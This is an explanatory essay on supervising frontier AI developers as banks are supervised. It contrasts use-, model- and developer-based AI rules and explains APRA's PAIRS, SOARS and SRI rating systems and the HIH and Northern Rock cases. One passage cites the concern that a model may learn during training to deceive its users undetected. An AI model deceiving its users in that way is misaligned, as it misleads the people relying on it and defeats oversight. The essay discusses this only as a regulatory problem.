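# Rating frontier AI developers by impact and probability, as prudential supervisors rate banks

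## What is the difference between regulating an AI use, a model and a developer?

Prudential supervision is the continuing oversight of a financial institution's soundness by officials who can demand information from it and require it to change. These officials can't watch every bank and insurer equally closely, so many of them base their level of attention on how much harm an institution's failure would do and how likely that failure is. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) instead set duties according to what someone does with the software. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts hiring software in a "high-risk" class with extra duties. A use tier is a class of this kind, which the law assigns to an application of AI.

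Could officials usefully rate the companies that build the most capable AI, much as supervisors rate banks, while keeping the use tiers in force? The idea comes from the Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS), which the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) used to score institutions from 2002. APRA has since retired PAIRS, and anyone who wants to copy it for AI has to take that into account. In October 2020, APRA (2020) announced a successor, the Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model, and expected to finish the changeover by June 2021. The SRI Model still considers an institution's systemic significance and its level of risk, so it keeps the basic pairing of impact and probability.

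### The models and the companies that build them

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into many applications. One office might use the model to draft a contract, another to write software and a third to sort job applications. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

In December 2026 the leading frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among them. Four other American companies, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also make models. China has many more developers. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which foreigners tend to know, Gul lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and several more.

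Independent testing shows the same pattern among the leading developers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a composite of capability tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The same three companies led when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index three weeks earlier, but the top model then was Claude Opus 5.5, which by mid-November had fallen behind all three models above.

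That is a short window, and the wider field changes faster. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan entered the AI model market in June 2026, according to Gul, and by the end of the month its model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A list of companies can also go out of date, though at the very top it seems to change more slowly than a list of models.

### Three things a rule can attach to

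In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan distinguish rules that apply to a use of AI, to a model, and to the company that develops models. They favour regulating the company, so they describe the other two approaches as critics, but their examples are concrete.

Their example of regulating a **use** is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It covered AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan, insurance, healthcare or education. Developers, distributors and business users of such a system would have had to write a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment. The bill would have applied, for example, to a company that bought software to screen job applicants.

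People who prefer this approach say that it leaves developers free to experiment and puts the duties where the harm occurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the duties can apply very widely. The bill defined a "decision" to include smaller choices that feed into a final one, so an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description might also have needed the paperwork. Their example is a small business, which by their own description the bill exempted, but the point holds for a larger employer. Their second objection, which bears more on frontier developers, is that an employer is badly placed to find out whether a model has learned during training to deceive its users.

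Rules that regulate **a model** usually apply when its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make it, passes a threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of a model above it would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Supporters of model-based rules like that they burden only a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology as they see fit.

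California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's training-compute threshold. They add that training compute is hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation that produced artificial training data.

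A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the US government first adopted that figure in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold can therefore miss a dangerous small model while covering many ordinary large ones. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted such thresholds anyway. The EU lets a developer rebut the presumption its threshold creates by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

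Entity-based regulation means rules triggered by features of a company, not of a product or its use. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect a spending trigger to need revising less often than a compute threshold, and they think generalist legislators can follow corporate spending more easily than training methods.

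Their main argument compares drugs with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve drugs product by product. A bank provides its service continuously, and a breakdown in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks. If a developer guards a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolishes an internal safety check, no property of any model has changed. A rule about models, or about a use such as hiring, would not cover either event.

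The comparison is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can alter it, monitor it or cut off a user at any time. It fits less well once the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run a copy and the developer can't recall it, so the model is more like the shipped drug.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves address two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They answer that banking law already has tests for common control, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms near the frontier. The second objection, which worries them more, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders, in which case a spending threshold would miss many sources of danger.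 They concede that entity-based rules might not be adequate then, but think such rules would still be needed for the risks that appear first at the frontier.

How near that world is depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones. In October, Artificial Analysis put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the leader on its index, up from 3 points. The firm changed the index's tests at the same time, which may account for some of the increase.

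The test for who falls under a law and the duties the law imposes can concern different things. A legislature could use a compute threshold for models to identify developers, then regulate those companies' security and governance. California's later law, SB 53, combines model and developer criteria in its trigger. As Maldonado describes it, the law defines a frontier model by the 10^26 compute threshold and keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, adds another possible trigger, the number of a model's commercial users, which would identify models that many others depend on. Of these triggers, it comes closest to how a bank supervisor assesses impact, because it measures who would suffer if something went wrong.

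### What a supervisor does

All of these triggers determine who falls under a rule, but not what officials do next. Prudential supervision is one approach to that next step.

A rule-writer sets duties in advance for everyone in a category. A court usually acts after something has gone wrong, and decides one dispute on the evidence the parties bring. A supervisor works between these two stages, overseeing the same institutions year after year. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, evaluate a new product before it reaches the market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can start with informal guidance and become more forceful if the institution doesn't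 improve.

APRA is a working example. It oversees most of Australia's financial industry outside the securities markets, and the figures that APRA gives for March 31, 2026 show how mixed a group that is:

| Institutions | Number | Assets (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other deposit-taking institutions | 128 | 6.7 trillion |
| Superannuation (retirement savings) funds | 79 | 3.1 trillion |
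| General insurers | 88 | 144.4 billion |
| Life insurers and friendly societies | 32 | 144.0 billion |
| Private health insurers | 28 | 21.2 billion |

APRA both writes rules and supervises, so the two are easy to compare. In late 2025 it made a rule limiting how much banks could lend to people with high debts relative to their income, which applies whether or not an official ever visits the bank. Under APRA's 2026-27 plan, officials also examine banks' lending practices directly, starting with loans to small and medium-sized businesses and moving to housing loans in the second half of the year. The plan also requires selected large superannuation trustees to each appoint an independent party to examine how they value assets that don't trade on an exchange. Legislators could hardly name those trustees in a statute in advance, and a court would probably hear about a bad valuation only after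 savers had lost money.

Under Wills's proposal for AI, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Regulators would still have to choose a trigger, but a crude one would be more tolerable. If a developer above the threshold turns out to pose little danger, officials can leave it mostly alone, which they can't do when the threshold itself triggers a fixed list of duties. Wills also sees a particular advantage in access to nonpublic information, because supervisors could learn of new capabilities before a release and see how a developer uses AI in its own work.

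The same discretion brings the main drawbacks. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, officials who grow too deferential to companies that could pay them far more, uncertainty for firms about what the supervisor expects, and a store of sensitive information that attackers would want. He thinks careful design and good hiring can manage these problems, though that depends heavily on who would take the job.

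### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Legislators and supervisors both call their work risk-based, and they mean different things by it.

In a law such as the EU AI Act, regulating an AI use means sorting activities into legal classes in advance. Legislators decide that hiring is a sensitive use, and anyone who supplies or uses AI for hiring then owes broadly the same duties, however careful or careless they are. A firm can work out its duties by reading the law. If legislators classify a use badly, the mistake lasts until they amend the law.

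For a supervisor, "risk based" means deciding how much attention to give each institution. In its published philosophy, APRA describes its approach as risk based, forward looking and outcomes focussed, and stresses the professional judgement of individual supervisors. Two banks with the same licence and the same duties can face very different supervisory intensity, which is how often, how deeply and how forcefully a supervisor examines an institution and intervenes in it. Officials can revise their judgement of the intensity needed when they learn something new, without waiting for legislation, but outsiders find that judgement much harder to check.

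By the figures above, the average deposit-taking institution that APRA supervises holds more than A$50 billion in assets, while the average private health insurer holds less than A$1 billion. It would make little sense for APRA's officials to spend equal time on each.

The two meanings overlap in places. APRA requires "certain larger entities" to assess their readiness for geopolitical shocks, so a judgement about size creates a specific duty, as a legal class would. Still, the two can operate side by side, as they already do in finance, where consumer protection law governs particular financial products and supervisors watch the institutions that sell them. Maldonado wants a similar separation for AI, in which rules on discrimination and surveillance apply to how people use a system and frontier laws cover only exceptional dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave room for some use-based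 rules.

It is easier to show that a rating of developers could coexist with other regulation than to show that it would add something. The high-risk label on a hiring tool doesn't indicate how well the developer of the underlying model protects that model from theft, and a rating of the developer could. But APRA uses its ratings to help divide its time among more than 300 institutions, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A supervisor could examine so few companies closely without scoring any of them, so a rating would need another justification, perhaps that it fixes in advance how serious a developer's weaknesses must be before officials step in.

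## How does APRA turn impact and probability into a level of supervision?

In February 2019 APRA had 656 staff and supervised about 510 institutions, according to the Australian Treasury's *APRA Capability Review* (2019). One division supervised roughly 122 large and diversified institutions, which held around 70% of the assets, and another supervised more than 340 smaller ones. A large institution could have a team of supervisors, while a single supervisor might cover several small ones.

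From October 2002, APRA used two linked tools to divide its supervisors' attention among institutions. With PAIRS, it estimated how likely each institution was to fail and how much damage its failure would do. With the Supervisory Oversight and Response System (SOARS), it used those ratings to assign the institution one of four supervisory stances, which determined how forcefully officials would act. The SRI Model later replaced both tools and combines impact and risk differently.

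### Scoring the risk of failure

Under PAIRS, a supervisor scored each institution in twelve categories, according to APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018). Nine covered risk: the board, management, risk governance (the committees, auditors and compliance staff who check on management), strategy and planning, liquidity, operations, credit, market and investment, and insurance. The other three covered capital support, the buffer available to absorb unexpected losses. Scores ran from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) in steps of 0.1.

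For the six risk categories from strategy to insurance, the supervisor gave two scores. One was for gross risk, which APRA calls inherent risk: the danger in what the institution does, before counting its controls or its capital. The other was for how well the institution managed and controlled that danger. Net risk was the simple average:

net risk = (gross risk + control score) ÷ 2

A bank with risky loans (3.0) and excellent checks on them (1.0) had a net credit risk of 2.0. A bank with safe loans (1.0) and poor checks (3.0) would also have scored 2.0, which looks odd. The second case was probably rarer than it might seem, because APRA expected controls to be in proportion to the risk, so a simple lender could have simple checks without scoring badly. For the board, management and risk governance, the supervisor gave a single net score.

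In a case study published by the International Organisation of Pension Supervisors, IOPS (2012), APRA explained how supervisors chose these numbers. A superannuation fund with investments spread across many products and markets would score between 0 and 0.5 for gross investment risk, and one concentrated in a single product or market would score above 3. A fund with standard software, simple products and no dependence on any one person had very low operational risk, while one with ageing computer systems and a history of unresolved problems with its contractors had high risk. In its PAIRS guide, APRA told supervisors that a strategy's apparent short-term success had no bearing on how risky it was.

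The supervisor then gave each of the nine risk categories a significance weight, a whole-number percentage that reflected how much the category mattered to that business. The weights added up to 100%, and the weighted average of the net scores was the institution's total net risk. A central team at APRA kept reference weights for each type of institution and could change them for a whole industry. IOPS reports that if the team decided liquidity risk was becoming more important, for example, it could raise the reference weight for liquidity, and supervisors would make their next assessments with the higher figure in mind.

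APRA calculated capital support as a separate weighted average. For most types of institution, half the weight went to capital coverage (mainly how far the institution's capital exceeded the legal minimum), a quarter to earnings and a quarter to the institution's ability to raise more capital. APRA made exceptions for mutuals, which belong to their customers and may have little access to public capital markets, and for branches of foreign banks, which depend on a head office abroad.

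APRA combined total net risk and capital support into an overall score from 0 to 4, which represented the chance that unexpected losses would be larger than the institution could absorb. Neither APRA's 2018 guide nor the 2012 case study gives the formula for this step, so an outsider can reproduce the steps before and after it but can't tell how much strong capital could make up for weak management. As IOPS described the system in 2012, this gap didn't affect most superannuation funds. A fund that promises its members no specific sum has no use for this kind of capital buffer, so APRA used its total net risk as its overall score.

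APRA called these ratings "ultimately subjective", although their decimal places could make them look more objective. To keep them consistent, a reviewer examined each assessment and a manager approved it. Supervisors also met in forums to compare their ratings of six to ten similar institutions. The forum could challenge a score, but the supervisor made the final decision. According to the case study, some supervisors found it hard to separate a risk from its controls after a 2008 revision required them to, and the system could overlook a serious weakness that fell outside the set categories.

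### From a score to a probability

An overall score of 4 didn't mean that an institution was twice as likely to fail as one with a score of 2. APRA treated it as 16 times as likely, because it raised the overall score to the fourth power to get a probability index:

probability index = overall score⁴

APRA chose the fourth power because it roughly matches the experience of credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to default. Defaults are very rare among borrowers with the best grades and rise steeply towards the bottom of the scale. The guide sets the index beside the agencies' grades, and a few of its rows show the shape of the curve:

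| Overall score | Probability index | Comparable credit rating | PAIRS probability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | AA- | Low |
| 1.5 | 5 | A- | Lower Medium |
| 2.0 | 16 | BBB- | Upper Medium |
| 3.0 | 81 | B+ | High |
| 4.0 | 256 | CCC | Extreme |

The index is relative. An institution with an index of 16 is about 16 times as likely to fail as one with an index of 1, but that doesn't mean it has a 16% chance of failure.

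The formula gives a fraction for scores below 1 (0.5⁴ is about 0.06), but APRA shows the index as 1 for every score up to 1.0. That range runs from AAA, the best credit rating, down to AA-, so PAIRS gave the safest institutions the same probability index. This is reasonable, because a supervisor's time is better spent telling a fairly safe bank from a weak one.

The curve's shape comes from the long-run default record of borrowers with agency credit ratings, and APRA doesn't present it as a fit to past failures among the institutions it supervises. The curve therefore supports the general claim that risk rises much faster than the score, but it gives less reason to trust the exact ratio of risk between any two institutions.

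### Measuring the damage

According to IOPS, in 2012 APRA started with an institution's total Australian assets when it rated the impact of a failure. The rating was Medium from A$400 million, High from A$4 billion and Extreme from A$40 billion. APRA multiplied general insurers' assets by three because it thought the face value understated the harm their failure would do. It also set a floor of A$80 million for the calculation, reasoning that even a small failure would probably damage public confidence in the financial system.

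The dollar thresholds went out of date as institutions merged and their assets grew, so APRA had to raise them in 2008. The upper limit for a Low rating went from A$250 million to A$400 million.

By 2018 APRA had rebuilt the impact index. It now started with an institution's liabilities, which for a bank are mostly what it owes to depositors and other lenders. For superannuation, APRA used the funds' net assets instead. It then gave less weight to branches of foreign banks, because they held no retail deposits. It gave more weight to reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy from one another, and to a few specialised products, including annuities and medical indemnity insurance, where customers might struggle to find another provider.

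APRA expressed these factors as market shares. An institution's share doesn't change when its whole industry grows, so the index avoided what APRA calls "threshold-creep". A fixed compute threshold for AI models has this problem, since it covers more models every year. The drawback of using shares is that if all banks doubled in size relative to the economy, the failure of any one of them would do more harm, but its market share would stay the same.

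Officials could raise the impact rating that the formula produced if an institution's failure would do more damage than you would expect from its liabilities, for instance because it dominated one type of business. In rare cases, they could lower the rating of an institution that took no money from the public.

### The attention index

To combine the two measures, APRA multiplied them and took the square root:

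attention index = √(probability index × impact index)

A bank with an impact index of 22.5 counts as High impact. If its overall score is 2.0, its probability index is 16 and its attention index is √(16 × 22.5), or about 19. If its lending standards then slip and its earnings fall, raising the overall score to 3.0, the probability index rises to 81 and the attention index to √(81 × 22.5), or about 43. The attention index more than doubles even though the bank is no larger and its failure would do no more damage than before.

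APRA's grid puts this bank beside larger and smaller ones:

| Probability rating (index) | Low impact (0.25) | Medium impact (2.25) | High impact (22.5) | Extreme impact (225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Lower Medium (5) | 1 | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| Upper Medium (16) | 2 | 6 | 19 | 60 |
| High (81) | 5 | 14 | 43 | 135 |
| Extreme (256) | 8 | 24 | 76 | 240 |

After its decline, the bank has an attention index of 43. A bank with ten times the impact and an overall score of only 2.0 has an index of 60, so it still ranks higher. Most institutions were far below both. APRA expected most to have medium impact, medium probability and an index of 6 or lower.

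The product of the two indices roughly measures expected damage, which is how likely a failure is times how bad it would be. Taking the square root keeps institutions in the same order but narrows the gaps between them, so an institution with 100 times the expected damage of another has only 10 times the attention index. Without the square root, a supervisor who followed the index literally would have almost no time left for small institutions. APRA used the index to help set priorities and plan how many staff it needed, but didn't claim to divide its officials' hours in exact proportion to it.

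APRA says that the calculation treats probability and impact as roughly equal in importance. That is true of the two indices, but the supervisor's overall score is raised to the fourth power before it is combined with the impact index. For scores of 1 or more, the formula simplifies to the overall score squared times the square root of the impact index. Doubling the score therefore quadruples the attention index, while the impact index would have to rise 16-fold to have the same effect. This makes it important that the supervisor's judgement is right, especially for institutions already in the worse half of the scale.

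### Four stances

The attention index helped APRA plan its work. To decide how to treat a particular institution, officials used SOARS, which relied on the descriptive ratings (Low, High and so on) rather than the indices. The 2010 edition of APRA's guide, *Supervisory Oversight and Response System*, shows a grid that matches each combination of probability and impact ratings to one of four stances: Normal, Oversight, Mandated Improvement or Restructure.

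In most of the grid, the probability rating determined the supervisory stance. An Upper Medium probability of failure led to Oversight and a High probability to Mandated Improvement. For institutions with an Extreme impact rating, APRA moved up one stance, so Upper Medium led to Mandated Improvement and High to Restructure. APRA explained in IOPS that these institutions are systemically important and their failure could do wider damage. The bank in the example, whose impact was High but not Extreme, would have moved from Oversight to Mandated Improvement as its score rose from 2.0 to 3.0.

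APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) describes how supervisors treated institutions in each stance. An institution in the Normal stance had sound governance and strong capital, and APRA expected it to keep its promises under any reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Supervisors consulted its managers, carried out reviews and analysed the data it submitted monthly, quarterly or annually. It still had to maintain an up-to-date recovery plan proportionate to its size and complexity.

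APRA put an institution in Oversight when supervisors found something that could make it vulnerable in extremely bad conditions, such as an aggressive business plan or a fixable, non-fatal weakness in controls. Supervisors then visited more often, asked for more detailed data, dealt directly with the board and could bring in outside auditors or actuaries to investigate. APRA usually relied on persuasion at this stage, and the institution usually agreed to a plan of action.

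In its 2010 edition, APRA was more relaxed about some of these institutions. It tolerated a business staying in Oversight permanently if the business was risky by nature and its leaders understood they had little room to take on more risk. It also accepted that an institution might be in Normal simply because its failure would harm few people. The 2017 edition contains neither passage.

In the Mandated Improvement stance, APRA moved from persuading an institution to requiring it to act. APRA used this stance when an institution's operations or circumstances could put its customers or the financial system at risk. The institution had to produce a remediation plan and carry it out within an agreed time. APRA could raise the institution's capital requirement, limit its dividends or growth, issue formal directions, or require it to replace senior people. Managers usually stayed in control, but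 APRA also began to prepare for the institution's possible failure. It examined ways to resolve the institution and, where relevant, checked whether the institution was ready for the government scheme that compensates depositors and policyholders.

An institution could not stay in Mandated Improvement indefinitely. It would recover and return to Oversight, leave the industry through a merger or orderly closure, or move to Restructure. APRA thought its work during Mandated Improvement was likely to make the most difference to whether customers got what they had been promised.

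Restructure was for institutions that were about to become unviable or that posed an unacceptable risk. By then they had proved unwilling or unable to fix serious weaknesses. APRA could withdraw the licence, appoint someone else to run the business, arrange a merger or put the company into liquidation. It mainly aimed to limit the losses of depositors, policyholders and fund members, whether or not the company survived.

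APRA aims for a low rate of failure, and the government's formal statement of expectations for the agency says that it shouldn't aim for zero. To prevent every failure, APRA would have to burden every institution with rules strict enough for the worst, which in its phrase would "harden the arteries of the financial system". It tries instead to spot trouble early enough to correct it or arrange an orderly exit. A bank that fails after months in Restructure, with its depositors protected, may therefore count as a success for the system, while one that fails suddenly from Normal would not.

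### What the SRI Model changed

APRA began to redesign PAIRS and SOARS in 2019, after misconduct at several institutions and a series of outside reviews. APRA says it did so mainly because the nature of risk was changing. Cyber attacks, operational breakdowns and poor behaviour inside financial companies had become more prominent. PAIRS had a category for operational risk, which included technology failures, but none specifically for cyber risk or culture. The new model has categories for cyber risk and for governance, culture, remuneration and accountability. It also has one for resolvability, which is how easily the authorities could restructure or close an institution without wider disruption, and one for how well superannuation funds serve their members.

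According to APRA's *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*, APRA still uses the SRI Model for every institution it regulates. The model has three parts: an impact tier, a risk assessment and a stage.

APRA places an institution in one of four impact tiers according to how much harm it could do. An institution in tier 1 could have a large effect on the financial system as a whole, and one in tier 2 could have some effect. An institution in tier 3 is unlikely to have a systemic effect, and one in tier 4 would have none. APRA assigns the tier using six indicators. During the model's pilot testing, APRA described the basis as size, complexity, substitutability (whether others could take over the institution's services), interconnectedness with other institutions, and resolvability. Size had dominated the PAIRS impact index, and most of the other qualities had entered only through adjustments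 or an official's override.

APRA also widened its definition of impact. The PAIRS impact rating measured the consequences of an institution's failure. APRA's *Industry Supervision Frequently Asked Questions* defines the impact tier by how failure, "imprudent behaviour or operational disruptions" could affect financial stability, economic activity and the Australian community. A solvent bank can do a great deal of damage if its payment system is down for a week, and so could an AI developer with healthy finances.

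#### Impact sets the depth of scrutiny

The impact tier determines how thoroughly supervisors assess an institution's risks. APRA says that institutions in tiers 1 and 2 get the broadest and deepest assessments, and those in tier 4 get a simpler one. PAIRS applied the same assessment model to every rated institution, regardless of size.

Before the SRI Model, impact had long affected how often APRA reviewed an institution. IOPS gives a target of one on-site review every 12 months for institutions with an Extreme impact rating and one every 36 months for those with a Low or Medium rating. In a later edition of the case study, IOPS (2019), APRA describes a minimum "baseline" of supervision for every superannuation fund, however small, which had to give officials enough information to identify the main risks. The SRI Model added a direct link between an institution's impact and the depth of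 the assessment itself.

With an impact tier, APRA examines the largest institutions deeply even if earlier assessments found nothing to worry about. This deals with a circular problem in the attention index, which rose and fell with the risk score. In the PAIRS grid, a bank with an impact index of 225 had an attention index of 60 when its probability of failure was Upper Medium and only 15 when it was Low. But the reliability of a risk score depends on how closely officials have looked. A supervisor who examines a large bank lightly may find little wrong and give it a good score, which then justifies another light examination.

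A simpler assessment is still more likely than a full one to miss a hidden weakness in a small institution in impact tier 4. APRA can accept that risk more easily because it classifies the failure of such an institution as having no systemic effect, although the institution's customers might find it harder to accept.

#### One bad rating can decide the result

Supervisors now rate risk with letters from A to F. APRA then applies a multiplier for external factors that affect a whole industry, such as the state of the economy. It describes the multiplier as an overlay that it can dial up or down as conditions change. If unemployment were rising, for example, APRA could adjust every bank's result for the greater risk to its loans without re-examining each bank. The order of the banks needn't change, but some may move into a more intensive stage of supervision. This is one reason ratings could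 shift more often than under PAIRS, as APRA expected.

The more important change is that, under the SRI Model, one sufficiently bad rating can determine the overall result, whatever the institution's strengths elsewhere. In the example in APRA's guide to the model, an institution's plentiful capital doesn't offset its poor rating for risk culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that shape how its people deal with risk.

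PAIRS would have treated the same institution more gently. Suppose that it scored 1.0 on everything except risk governance, the category closest to risk culture, where it scored 4.0, the worst possible. If risk governance had a weight of 10%, total net risk would be:

(0.9 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 4.0) = 1.3

An overall score of 1.3 gives a probability index of about 3, which is comparable to a credit rating of A, so an institution with the worst possible risk governance would have looked sound. Strong capital could have improved its result further.

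The fourth power was supposed to draw attention to high risks, but APRA applied it after averaging the categories, which had already diluted the single bad score. If APRA had raised each category to the fourth power before averaging, the same institution would have had an index of 26.5, in the High band. A supervisor could also have given risk governance more weight. With a weight of 30%, total net risk would have been 1.9 and the index about 13. But the weights were supposed to reflect how important a category was to the business, not how badly the institution had done in it.

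Averaging still has the advantage of making a rating less sensitive to mistakes. Under PAIRS, if a supervisor misjudged a category with a 10% weight by a full point, total net risk moved by only a tenth of a point. When one rating can decide the result, a single misjudgement can change it. This is a particular concern with risk culture, because supervisors can't calculate it from an institution's accounts as they can a capital ratio, and two experienced officials may disagree about it. Letting one rating decide the result makes sense if some weaknesses can bring down an institution that is otherwise strong, but it also makes it more important for supervisors to check one another's ratings.

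The risk assessment leads to one of five stages. Stage 1 is routine supervision, and Stage 5 is resolution, when the authorities restructure or close a failing institution. In between, APRA increases its scrutiny and demands. APRA says supervisors may have to consider formal enforcement as part of this process, depending on how serious the risks are. Under SOARS, they had generally relied on persuasion in the first two stances and kept legal powers for Mandated Improvement and Restructure.

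SOARS combined impact and probability at the last step, in the grid that moved the largest institutions up a stance. In the SRI Model, as APRA describes it, the impact tier is used earlier, to set how much supervisors need to find out, and the stage depends on what they find.

### Why the ratings are secret

Under PAIRS and SOARS, APRA told each institution its rating and stance so that it could respond to the concerns behind them, but used statutory confidentiality powers to stop the institution from making them public. APRA feared that a bad rating or a downgrade would make the market overreact or customers lose confidence without good reason. Banks are especially exposed to this risk because depositors who hear that the supervisor thinks their bank might fail may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals could cause the failure that the rating was meant to help prevent.

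Despite the secrecy, APRA recognised that an institution might have to disclose the more intrusive measures, such as the suspension of its licence, because companies listed on a stock exchange have a continuing duty to tell investors about important events.

Secrecy can also make it easier for supervisors to get information. In a survey of APRA staff for the Australian Treasury's review, 55% agreed that more public transparency about APRA's dealings with an individual institution would make that institution less open and cooperative. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the staff were judging a way of working that they were used to and that protected them from outside criticism. But the review panel wanted APRA to give up its "behind-closed-doors approach", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Capability Review of APRA calls for organisational and cultural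 change*. The panel proposed that institutions assess themselves every two years, and that both these self-assessments and APRA's assessment of each institution be made public.

In its letter to the industry about the SRI Model, APRA told institutions that the new ratings would be as confidential as the old ones. The rule covers an institution's impact tier as well as its stage, even though revealing that a very large bank is important wouldn't cause panic. The public therefore can't look up how APRA rated an institution in the months before it got into trouble, unless an inquiry or a court later discloses the rating.

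## Have such ratings caught failing institutions in time?

A supervisor's rating can fail in two ways. Officials may miss a danger and rate the institution too generously, or they may notice the danger and do too little about it, in which case even an accurate rating protects nobody. Better information and more expert staff could help with the first problem. The second calls for something that makes officials act, such as APRA's policy that no institution could stay in Mandated Improvement indefinitely.

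### HIH and the origin of PAIRS

HIH, Australia's second-largest general insurer, collapsed in March 2001 with an estimated shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission (a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence) led by the judge Neville Owen found that HIH had for years set aside too little money to pay future claims. In his 2003 report, Owen concluded that APRA, the prudential regulator created only in 1998, hadn't caused the collapse, but he criticised how it had supervised the company.

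APRA introduced PAIRS 19 months after HIH collapsed, but in its case study for IOPS it describes the improvements it made after the collapse as "not directly related to the failure". They were meant to help its supervisors make better risk judgements, act quickly and consistently, and watch problem institutions more closely. You would expect those aims from a supervisor that had just seen a large insurer fail, so HIH probably made the work more urgent, even if a young agency would have needed some such system anyway.

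APRA had not rated HIH under PAIRS, so we can't tell from this case whether PAIRS would have caught the problem. Under any formula, a supervisor who accepted the insurer's own estimate of its future claims would have rated it as safer than it was. APRA told IOPS that the risk-based approach took time to become part of its culture, and that one of its main challenges was to keep supervisors from treating assessments as a box-ticking exercise.

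### Northern Rock under ARROW

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) used a system called ARROW, which combined a firm's potential impact with the probability that something would go wrong. InsureReinsure describes it as a framework for identifying risks to the FSA's objectives. The FSA rated Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets, as high impact.

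The FSA was much less concerned about the probability. In February 2006, a review panel put Northern Rock under the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). On September 14, 2007, about 17 months before the next major review was due, depositors began what the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

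The FSA's internal auditors then examined what had gone wrong. The panel had received all the required paperwork, but the rules didn't require any serious financial analysis, so the supervisors had supplied none. The auditors thought such an analysis might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's ambitious growth targets, narrow margins and reliance on financial markets, especially if it had compared the bank with its peers.

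The FSA did little to revisit its generous judgement. The panel had marked a few issues for "close and continuous supervision", but the supervisors apparently didn't realise that this meant regularly reassessing Northern Rock's risks as new issues arose. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that they held no close and continuous meetings with the bank in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007 before the crisis began that August. Of those eight meetings, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each over the same part of 2007. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the list of steps that the FSA expected a firm to take to reduce its risks.

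The way the bank's supervision was organised can't have helped. Until February 2007, teams that dealt mainly with insurance groups supervised the bank. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and none of them met the bank's senior management during the period under review.

Some of this looks like a failure to act on a known danger. When the FSA's leaders appeared before Parliament, Michael Fallon, a member of the Treasury Committee, asked why they had done nothing if they had known for two years that Northern Rock's funding made its business model "extreme". According to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, replied that the combination of events was unprecedented and that nobody could have foreseen it. But a supervisor doesn't need to foresee a particular crisis to ask how a bank would cope if its lenders stopped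 lending.

The FSA's head of internal audit, Rosemary Hilary, supported the ARROW framework but blamed the way officials had applied it. Her team compared Northern Rock with five other firms and found its supervision at the extreme end of the range. The FSA's board added, in a statement carried in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, that acceptable supervision wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome.

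The comparison with other firms is good evidence that Northern Rock was unusual. But the auditors worked for the FSA, and their findings also point to faults in the system. The system let a panel relax supervision of a high-impact bank without financial analysis, and nothing in it prompted anyone to reconsider the level of scrutiny later. This is a practical example of the circular problem with PAIRS's attention index, where a good rating leads to lighter scrutiny.

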